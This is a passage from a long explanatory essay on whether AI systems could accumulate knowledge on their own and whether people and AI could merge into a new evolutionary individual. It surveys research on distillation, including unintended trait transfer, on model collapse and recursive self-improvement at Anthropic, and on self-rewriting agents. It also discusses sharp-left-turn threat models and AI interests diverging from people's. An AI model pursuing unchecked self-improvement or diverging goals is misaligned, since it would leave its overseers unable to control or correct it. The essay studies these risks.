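Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, reviewed the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (January 2025). He thought the two sides often had different kinds of learning in mind. People generate ideas, keep the ones that make sense, and build on them without any obvious limit. Over thousands of years they went from no science to rockets, with nobody supplying the answers. Byrnes thought that language models had mostly absorbed the results of that process from human writing and did rather little of it themselves.

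Byrnes uses the distinction to explain why each side finds its own argument convincing. An AI that stays close to human data may pick up human values fairly easily, since judging what people want is often easier than achieving it. An AI that learns on its own can discover that its physics is wrong, because a bridge designed with bad physics falls down, but it gets no similar feedback when its goals are wrong. Byrnes therefore considers human evolution a poor analogy for building AI, but still takes seriously the possibility of a sharp left turn once AI systems accumulate knowledge for themselves.

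## Whether AI systems could cross a threshold of their own

AI systems would cross a threshold of their own if their knowledge kept growing after people stopped adding to it. In the simple model of culture, knowledge grows without limit when p + g exceeds 1, where p is the share of knowledge that survives each generation and g is the new knowledge that each existing unit leads to. Human culture already meets this condition. Whether AI could meet it separately depends only on what AI systems can retain and discover without people.

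Better retention makes the condition easier to meet. A culture that loses a tenth of its knowledge each generation needs a g above 0.1, while one that loses a thousandth needs a g above only 0.001. If a culture lost nothing, its knowledge would grow exponentially at any constant g above zero. The difficulty would then be keeping g from falling as the easy discoveries ran out.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that people need to learn from one another because brains are limited in size and lives are short, and that neither limit applies to AI in the same way. He still expected AI to need social learning in practice, in order to use what people already know.

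### Copying, distilling and merging

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together with the network's design they determine how it responds to an input. Computers store them in discrete states, so the thousandth copy can be identical to the first, as with the messages in Turchin's relay stations. Each copy has all the original's skills, including those nobody could put into words.

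Cannell pointed out that chips holding weights in analog form, roughly as synapses do, could use much less energy but would make the weights harder to read out. A reader answered that engineers could still copy the network by training another one on the chip's outputs. Cannell largely agreed, and their remaining disagreement was about how slow and expensive this copying would be.

The more serious limit is that a model's weights fit only that model's design. If a new model has more layers or different connections, developers can't simply load the old weights into it. A copy is therefore more like the same individual living on than like a child. A successor with a new design instead inherits data, code and research methods, much of which people can also read.

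Distillation can pass skills between networks of different designs. A "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", often including the probabilities the teacher gave to answers it didn't choose. If the teacher assigns a picture of a 2 a small chance of being a 3 and almost no chance of being a 4, the student learns something about all three shapes. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean left every 3 out of a student's training pictures. After they corrected the student's bias against answering 3, it recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test.

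Distillation preserves what the teacher does on the training examples, but not necessarily how the teacher does it, so a student may fail on cases the examples didn't cover. Distillation can also pass on traits nobody meant to teach. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to prefer owls and had it generate lists of numbers. After they trained a copy of the original model on those numbers, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal much more often. The preference generally didn't transfer between models that had started from different weights.

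Companies guard against distillation. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now prevents some customers from editing the model's earlier context. Anthropic says this makes it harder to copy Claude's abilities on a large scale.

Merging combines the weights of several models, most simply by averaging them. Averaging can fail even when the models do the same thing. Suppose two networks each calculate x − y with two internal units. In one, unit 1 holds x, unit 2 holds y, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. In the other, unit 1 holds y, unit 2 holds x, and the output is unit 2 minus unit 1. After averaging, both units hold (x + y)/2 and both output weights are 0, so the merged network always gives 0.

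Averaging works better on models adapted from the same original model, because their units still tend to match. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged several versions of the same image classifier, and the result was often more accurate than the best single version. In this respect merging resembles interbreeding, which works between close relatives.

### Why good copies are not enough

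Copying an AI system exactly prevents any loss of skill, but it also removes variation. In Henrich's model, a skill improves only when some learners surpass their teacher. Exact copies are only as skilled as the original, however many there are, so any improvement has to come from what they do after they are copied.

Copies can work on different problems, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose N copies estimate something, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Averaging their answers is then as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

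N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

If the correlation r between copies' judgments is 0.5, a million copies are worth about two independent judges, and if r is 0.01, they are worth about 100. Using models from different companies may help less than hoped. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, and most answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

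Another reason Cannell expects less from copying is that people have already written down much of the most important knowledge. Even if he is right, nobody can read more than a small fraction of it. Someone who finishes a book a week for 50 years will have read about 2,600 books, while developers can train a language model on the equivalent of millions and then copy the model. Copying may therefore do more to bring knowledge together in one place than to keep it from being lost.

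Making an AI system worth copying is also expensive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of the computing power that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used for research and development in 2024. The other 90 percent went to experiments, so at least in that case, most of the computing power behind a new generation was used to find out what to train.

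A model's own output is an easy source of training data, but relying on it can make later models worse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next one on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline "model collapse".

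Rare knowledge tends to disappear first. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents and the next model trains on 1,000 of them, the chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. In that case, the model can't pass the fact on. A craft that only a few people on an island know can disappear in the same way.

Keeping the old data can prevent this. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) worked out a simple case in which each model fits a linear equation to noisy data produced by the one before. If the new data replace the old, the error after n generations is n times as large as after one. If developers keep all the data, the error is only

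1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times as large, which never exceeds about 1.64. That protects p but adds nothing to g. For a model to learn something new from its own output, something has to separate the good output from the bad. AlphaZero had the rules of the game to determine who had won, and a model that writes programs can run them.

### Experiments with generations of agents

Researchers have tried to produce cumulative culture in artificial agents. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, 2024) used reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Agents in each generation could watch a member of the previous generation while also exploring for themselves. The tasks included visiting goals in the right order and finding a short route between cities.

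In one version, the agents' weights stayed fixed and each generation passed on what it had learned during an episode, which Cook compares to accumulating knowledge. In the other, each generation was a new round of training that changed the weights, which is more like accumulating skill. Culture accumulated in both versions when agents balanced imitation with learning on their own, and later agents did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. The balance matters because g is zero for an agent that only imitates and p is zero for one that only explores. But these tasks have a best possible answer, which limits how much the agents could discover.

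In a later experiment, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 language-model agents play a game in which one player gives away some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. The more successful half survived into the next generation, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and richer, while groups of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash didn't. Claude's strategies improved on earlier ones, but this game also limits how far they can improve, because a player can give away at most everything it has.

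In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues put 24 to 200 language-model agents in a group and repeatedly asked random pairs to choose a name, rewarding them if they chose the same one. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, yet the whole group settled on a shared name. The shared name is a piece of culture, but the culture isn't cumulative, because agreeing on a name doesn't help the agents do anything harder later.

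The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, comes closest to what the threshold requires. It is a programming agent that rewrites its own code. Each new version takes a coding test, and an archive keeps the working versions so that later ones can build on any of them. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on one set of real software problems and from 14 to 31 percent on another. Both retention and self-feeding invention contributed to these gains, since the system did worse without the archive and also did worse when the part that proposed changes couldn't improve.

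Even so, the language model inside the agent never changed. The gains came from improvements such as better file-editing tools, and people had chosen the tests. These experiments show that artificial agents can build on their predecessors' work for a while, as the homing pigeons did, but none of them shows open-ended accumulation.

### When AI research speeds up AI research

AI research is a better place to look for self-reinforcing invention, because each discovery can improve the system that searches for the next one. People often call this "recursive self-improvement". Cunningham and a colleague point out in a note for METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, that some people use the term for any such feedback and others only for full autonomy or explosive growth.

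Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no increase in outside inputs such as staff or chips. This is a stricter condition than p + g > 1, because knowledge that grows by a steady 2 percent a generation satisfies p + g > 1 without accelerating.

Whether growth accelerates depends on how the rate of discovery responds to past discoveries. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same ability. If doubling A raises the rate of discovery by 41 percent, A's percentage growth slows because discovery hasn't kept up with A. If the rate of discovery also doubles, percentage growth stays steady. If it rises by 130 percent, percentage growth accelerates.

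In most industries that economists have studied, discovery falls behind because ideas become harder to find. AI has an additional loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this is strong enough to sustain acceleration if

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI ability > 1

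They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and put the first term at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make research about 15 percent more productive.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Compounding 9 percent over 16 points gives a factor of about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point.

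The 15 percent threshold is no more certain than the estimate. It is based on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that efficiency improves tenfold a year when every part of building a model is counted. With that figure, the return to research is ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below their estimate of 9 percent. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models rose 100-fold in six months. The calculation helps show what to measure, but we can't yet use it to determine which side of the threshold AI is on.

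The loop could also strengthen and then stall. Suppose training a model has two steps that take equal time, and AI makes one of them 100 times faster. The total time falls from 2 units to 1.01, so training is not quite twice as fast. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better programs, sped up one important calculation in the training of the company's Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut their training time by 1 percent.

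Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a "growth spurt". They also think AI progress could speed up in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, but be much slower in other useful work. In their note for METR, though, Cunningham and his colleague say the evidence for any one bottleneck isn't overwhelming and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

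### What is happening at Anthropic

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's main internal platform.

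According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the index on internal work records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. It found no area where Claude worked fully autonomously, which would mean identifying a problem, solving it and deploying the solution without people.

These shares don't measure how much faster research is going. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead. But people still have to check the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic.

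Spending on AI is an even less direct measure. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 worth in late August. Researchers presumably find it worth the money, but the chart doesn't measure how much their research output changed.

Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a 22 September report on the model's abilities and risks, found no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. It also judged the model far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers.

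METR's later investigation, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found a larger change. Capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Part of the evidence came from models that Anthropic hadn't released.

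The two findings are closer than they look. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for somewhat more than half of the extra speed, AI alone has made it a little more than 1.5 times as fast. That would still be below the doubling that Anthropic set as its mark. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought the company had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Outsiders can't fully check either judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The report adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One doubling with such a wide range is weak evidence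 for that timeline, although the direction of change is clear.

### Faster growth or a new regime

Doubling the speed of research would be a remarkable event within human culture, but printing also sped up the growth of knowledge without starting a separate culture. In an earlier online debate about takeoff, one participant reasoned much as Cannell does and concluded that an AI that accumulated culture somewhat faster than people would be one more contributor to the human economy. Another replied that the limits on human accumulation are mostly biological, since people age, sleep, think slowly and can't run several copies of themselves, and that an AI could therefore escape many of these limits at once.

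Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a way to separate speed from self-amplification. He defines a reproduction number for improvements in AI research, much as Kulveit did for ideas:

R = χa/σ

Here, *a* is how much a gain in AI ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that effect that survives testing and makes it into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones over successive development cycles if R is above 1, and its effects die away if R is below 1.

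More money or staff can make progress faster without changing R. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R never reaches 1, but feedback from AI still brings a distant milestone forward from 96 years away to 74. He chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to forecast. Conversely, a system can have an R slightly above 1 for some time before anyone notices the acceleration.

The length of the development cycle limits how sudden the change can be. In this model, an advantage can grow by at most a factor of R each cycle. If a cycle takes six months and R is 1.5, the advantage needs at least ten months to double. For it to double in a week, R would have to be about 67 million. A takeoff within days would therefore need a far shorter cycle, perhaps one in which agents improve their own tools, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, without waiting for anyone to train a new model.

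Measuring one company may also miss the threshold. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's. Neither would amplify its improvements alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. Burtsev shows that this can happen in larger networks too. The effect resembles that of migrants who bring together ideas from separate groups.

The most useful measurement would be how much research productivity rises with each additional point of AI ability when staff and computing power are held constant. If this gain grew from one model to the next and passed the threshold, that would suggest a new regime, while a steady or falling gain would suggest ordinary acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying research teams' labour and computing power, which is expensive, or asking managers how much more they could achieve with twice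 as much of each. Burtsev would also track how many AI-made improvements carry over to the next system and how quickly new ones become harder to find.

All of these could show that AI research is accelerating itself while people still choose the problems and judge the results. To test whether AI could accumulate knowledge without people, researchers would have to give a population of agents a fixed amount of computing power and no new human data or advice, then follow it for many generations. If discoveries dwindled once the agents had got all they could from human writing, the population would be below the threshold. If later generations kept solving problems that earlier ones couldn't, the population would probably be above the threshold.

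## Whether people and AI could form a new individual

AI systems that kept making discoveries without people would amount to a second culture. The transition could also recur if people and machines joined into a larger unit, as cells joined into bodies. By the biologists' criteria, that unit would be a new individual only if it reproduced as a whole and competed with others of its kind, and its parts could no longer reproduce alone. Human societies don't meet these criteria, but several writers think AI could change that.

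The most detailed proposal comes from Paul Rainey of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology. He was one of the biologists who got bacterial mats to reproduce through their cheats.

### An AI that children inherit

Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that natural selection among groups can't explain how groups first came to reproduce, because it only works on groups that already reproduce. His explanation is "ecological scaffolding", in which the surroundings supply what the group lacks.

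He imagines bacteria in a pond that can get enough oxygen only by clinging to reeds at the surface. They form a mat around each reed. When a mat grows too heavy, it sinks, and cells from another mat settle on the bare reed. The gaps between reeds keep the mats separate, and each new mat resembles the one its founders came from. The mats therefore compete and leave offspring, although the cells have no adaptations for living in groups. Over time, selection may favour cells whose mats can reproduce without the reeds.

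Rainey's colleagues tried something similar with two unlike partners, a red and a green strain of bacteria. They put equal mixtures, which look yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of these communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain took over every community within 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest communities, both strains survived. A rule imposed from outside can therefore hold a partnership together. The evidence that partners would then evolve their own ways of staying together comes from a mathematical model, not from this experiment.

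For people, the scaffold would be a law requiring everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy their device's contents to one for each child. The unit that varies and reproduces would be a person together with an AI. The AIs would differ because each had learned from its user, and copying would make a child's AI resemble a parent's. Nothing would have to be added to human DNA. Rainey suspects that inheritance from one parent would work best, as it does for mitochondria.

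These pairs would compete through the number of children they had. Suppose half of all families use assistant P and have 2.4 children on average, while the other half use assistant Q and have 2.0. If every child inherits the family's assistant, P's share rises to about 55 percent in one generation and 71 percent in five. If only one child in ten inherits it and the rest pick between the two at random, P's share never reaches 51 percent.

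Present-day assistants are closer to the second case. A company can update millions of copies at once, and the model a parent uses today will probably be obsolete before their newborn can talk to it. Rainey writes that the microbes in our bodies would evolve as a unit with us if babies got them only from their mothers and no microbes moved between people afterwards. A software update that reaches every user completely breaks that condition.

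Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable". A government could pass the law quickly, but selection would take far longer. The 35 rounds with bacteria took 70 days, whereas 35 human generations take nearly 900 years.

Rainey also considers the objection that AI may be nothing special, because people have always depended on tools. Hammers, for example, affect how well people live, and people improve the design and pass it on. He replies that a hammer barely responds to its user, while AI learns and reacts in real time. This difference is a good reason to expect people to become dependent on AI quickly, but it doesn't speed up inheritance, which still has to wait until people have children.

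### Transitions from within

The eukaryotic cell formed from two organisms that had each lived independently, but AI has no such past because people made it. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) therefore proposes a new category, the autogenic transition, in which a lineage produces a component from within itself and parents come to pass it on reliably to their offspring. The lineage and the component then vary, reproduce and undergo selection as one unit.

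The article appeared in *Comptes Rendus. Biologies*, and earlier versions are in the PhilSci Archive, a philosophy of science repository. In an early version, Rainey called inherited AI a "synthetic endosymbiosis". His closest biological precedent was the peroxisome, a compartment that cells build for themselves and pass on when they divide. In a revised version, he relied instead on transmissible cancers. For example, a facial tumour in Tasmanian devils began in one animal's cells and now spreads from animal to animal, evolving as its own lineage.

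That example shows that something a body produces can become a separate evolving population, but the result is a parasite, which is nearly the opposite of a merger. Rainey's other examples don't become separate enough. A duplicated gene remains part of the same organism. Language comes closer, since every child acquires one, but it has no evolutionary interests apart from those of its speakers. The bacterial mats are his best case of a component that arose within a group and changed how the group reproduces, but he classes them as an ordinary merger of relatives. The category is therefore coherent but has no clear natural example.

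Inherited AI is one of three routes Rainey describes. In the second, AI systems might copy themselves and evolve separately, then form partnerships with people. Their interests could diverge from ours, so each side would need ways to punish or abandon a bad partner. In the third, AI might persist and keep learning without leaving descendants. Rainey places today's language models in this group. Such a system can affect which people do well, but it produces no human–AI offspring for selection to act on.

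This distinction is a problem for the best-known version of the idea, which Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg published in PNAS in September 2025. They imagine a global system that is "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function" (quoted in Bownds, 2025, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*). *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) explains that people would provide reproduction and energy, while AI would be the informational hub. This system would not be an individual by the standard Rainey set a year later. He allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with particular AI systems. Without such a restriction, selection would have to act on whole societies and their AI, and societies rarely reproduce.

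Rainey and Hochberg point out that AI already influences whom people meet, what jobs they get and what education they can get. All of these may affect how many children people have, but housing costs also affect this.

The journal version adds a more promising candidate, the company. Companies vary and compete, but they don't usually leave offspring that resemble them. A restaurant chain could do so if an AI chose its menu, set its prices, and hired and trained its staff. The owners could copy the AI into new premises, and the new branch would closely resemble the old one. They would open more branches with the designs that worked well, and could repeat this many times within a human generation.

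In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt treats replicating organizations of this kind as the new individual. He thinks it is still unclear how people and self-copying AI lineages could otherwise be subject to the same process of selection.

These companies would reproduce much as the Cistercian abbeys did, with an AI in place of the rule and the books. Like the abbeys, they would recruit from outside families, and their cooks and waiters could have children who never worked in a restaurant. If there is a new individual here, it consists mainly of routines, and the people in it come and go. Rainey expects such companies to select and keep people who comply with the AI, which could be unpleasant for the staff whether or not the company counts as an individual.

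### AI as one more symbiosis

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, uses a looser test in his book *What Is Intelligence?* In the chapter *Evolutionary Transition*, he credits Turchin with describing something very like the major transitions decades before biologists did. He treats AI as the latest in a series of symbiotic mergers. Farming joined people to crops and livestock. Steam engines gave people the energy in coal, as mitochondria gave cells a new energy supply. The electrical grid coordinated distant places as a simple nervous system does. AI now adds "complex predictors", which he compares to brains and expects to outnumber people soon. He thinks the mergers are speeding up because each produces a better learner.

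Turchin's definition fits this series only loosely. A metasystem transition, in his sense, unites copies of one kind of system under a new mechanism of control, whereas a symbiosis joins unlike partners and needn't put either in charge. For AI to bring about such a transition, it would have to control many people, as the hub in Rainey and Hochberg's proposal might. Agüera y Arcas mostly rejects questions about who is in charge. He cites the anthropologist James C. Scott's argument that wheat dominates the farmer, though Agüera y Arcas finds it hard to say who exploits whom. But he admits that AI differs from wheat because it can model human behaviour, including people's attempts to control others.

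Agüera y Arcas's best example of a merger comes from a computer experiment called bff. He and his colleagues filled a computer's memory with short random strings, then repeatedly joined two of them, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated them again. Programs that copied themselves eventually appeared. He thinks they arose when smaller pieces of self-copying code merged and then copied themselves only as a whole. That change from copying separately to copying only as a whole is the first feature he lists in defining a major transition.

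His human examples lack that feature. He contrasts New Yorkers with the Pirahã of the Amazon, who can walk into the forest without tools and return days later with food. He writes that city dwellers can't survive on their own any more than a cell from your body could. He adds that a nuclear explosion high above the United States could destroy most of the country's electronics and lead to mass death, while the Pirahã would hardly notice. These are good examples of dependence, but New Yorkers, unlike cells, can still move away and have children elsewhere.

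### The global brain

The idea that society is an organism is much older than computers. Nejad Kourki finds versions of it in Plato's *Republic* and Hobbes's *Leviathan*. Francis Heylighen, who edited Principia Cybernetica with Turchin and Joslyn, gave the idea a technical form in the 1990s. He proposed that people and computers linked by the internet were becoming a nervous system for the planet, a "global brain". In 2012 he and his colleagues founded an institute in Brussels to study the global brain.

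Heylighen and Johan Bollen built a small model of how such a brain might learn. They made a web of 150 common English nouns with random links between them and asked volunteers to move from each word to the most closely related one available. Every choice strengthened the link it used. If people went from A to B and then to C, the system also strengthened a direct link from A to C. Sensible associations that nobody had designed gradually replaced the random links. The web learned roughly as Turchin thought animals do, by changing its connections through experience.

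Heylighen continues Turchin's programme without the manifesto's ruling group of immortals. He expects coordination to emerge from many local interactions, with no central controller and no need to wire brains together.

Like Turchin's super-being, however, the global brain is the only one of its kind, so it can't compete with others or leave offspring. A mule can't reproduce either and is still an organism, but its heart and lungs work together because selection acted on generations of horses and donkeys. The global brain has no ancestors, so its parts can only come to work together through design or through learning within its one lifetime. The experiment with nouns suggests that learning can produce some useful organization, but it was an easy case, because the volunteers had nothing to gain by corrupting the links, whereas people who sell things online often do.

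### Dependence without a merger

Dependence alone doesn't create an individual. If farming stopped, most people alive would starve, but a farmer's children can become sailors and his seed grain can go to a neighbour. Modern law and science could hardly function without writing, yet people who can't read still have children. The table compares these partnerships with that of aphids and their bacteria, using the strict criteria.

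| Partners | Do they reproduce as a unit? | Do the units compete? | Have the parts lost the ability to reproduce alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aphids and their bacteria | Yes, mothers pass the bacteria on | Yes | Almost entirely |
| Farmers and wheat | No, children and seed go separate ways | Only loosely, as farming societies | Wheat mostly has, people haven't |
| People and today's AI | No, children don't inherit a parent's model | No, although models compete for users | People haven't, and AI never reproduced alone |
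| People and AI under Rainey's law | Yes, while the law lasts | Yes, but slowly | Not at first |
| Companies run by an AI that can be copied | Yes, if the copies carry the routines | Yes | No, staff have families of their own |
| Humanity and a global brain | No | No, there is only one | No |

Dependence could still become a merger if it reached reproduction. Suppose that after many generations most people could conceive only with treatment that relied on an AI inherited from their parents. They would be in much the same position as aphids. Nothing like this is happening. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says that Rainey's latest article sets out conditions for a transition but does not predict one.

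A person and an AI might also become one mind without becoming one evolutionary unit. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) replies to Rainey and Hochberg by separating these two possibilities. A navigation system can become indispensable and still be an external aid. Shi argues that a shared mind would need memories that both partners can use and revise over time. What the person recalls would have to change the AI's record, and that record would have to change what the person later remembers or infers. The shared memory would also have to carry over from one kind of task to another. Shi thinks no human–AI pair has been shown to meet these requirements, although some already have stable routines in which each responds to the other. His question is closer to what Turchin hoped for, since Turchin cared about joining minds and said little about joint reproduction.

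### What people could lose

In past mergers, the parts lost much of their independence, sometimes unequally. In the eukaryotic cell, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the whole cell, while the other became the mitochondrion. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, because selection would not depend on which partner had created the other.

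Hochberg is less worried, saying in the Max Planck Institute's announcement that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because the parts lost autonomy in many transitions that still produced more stable forms of life. The wholes did become more stable, but that is little reassurance to people, who have plans for their lives, unlike the bacterium that became a mitochondrion. *Cognition spaces* (2026) raises a related worry, that selection on human–AI pairs could follow pressures that are increasingly opaque to human values. For example, selection could favor pairs that have many descendants even if they are miserable.

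*Instrumental succession* argues for actively pursuing a merger between people and AI, and describes it as already under way because developers build language models from human thought. But a model can resemble human thought without sharing a reproductive fate with people, just as a library consists of human thought without having merged with people.

According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg want people to steer towards cooperative integration while keeping human agency. These aims are compatible only up to a point, because a complete transition would take away people's ability to reproduce independently. Anyone who wants to keep that ability has to want the transition to stop before it is complete.

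Much of the danger would come centuries before selection produced a new individual. Rainey's law would give governments and religious groups a chance to bias the algorithms that parents pass to their children, and he doubts that anyone could keep the inherited information free of outside influence. That could harm the first generation of children to inherit an AI.
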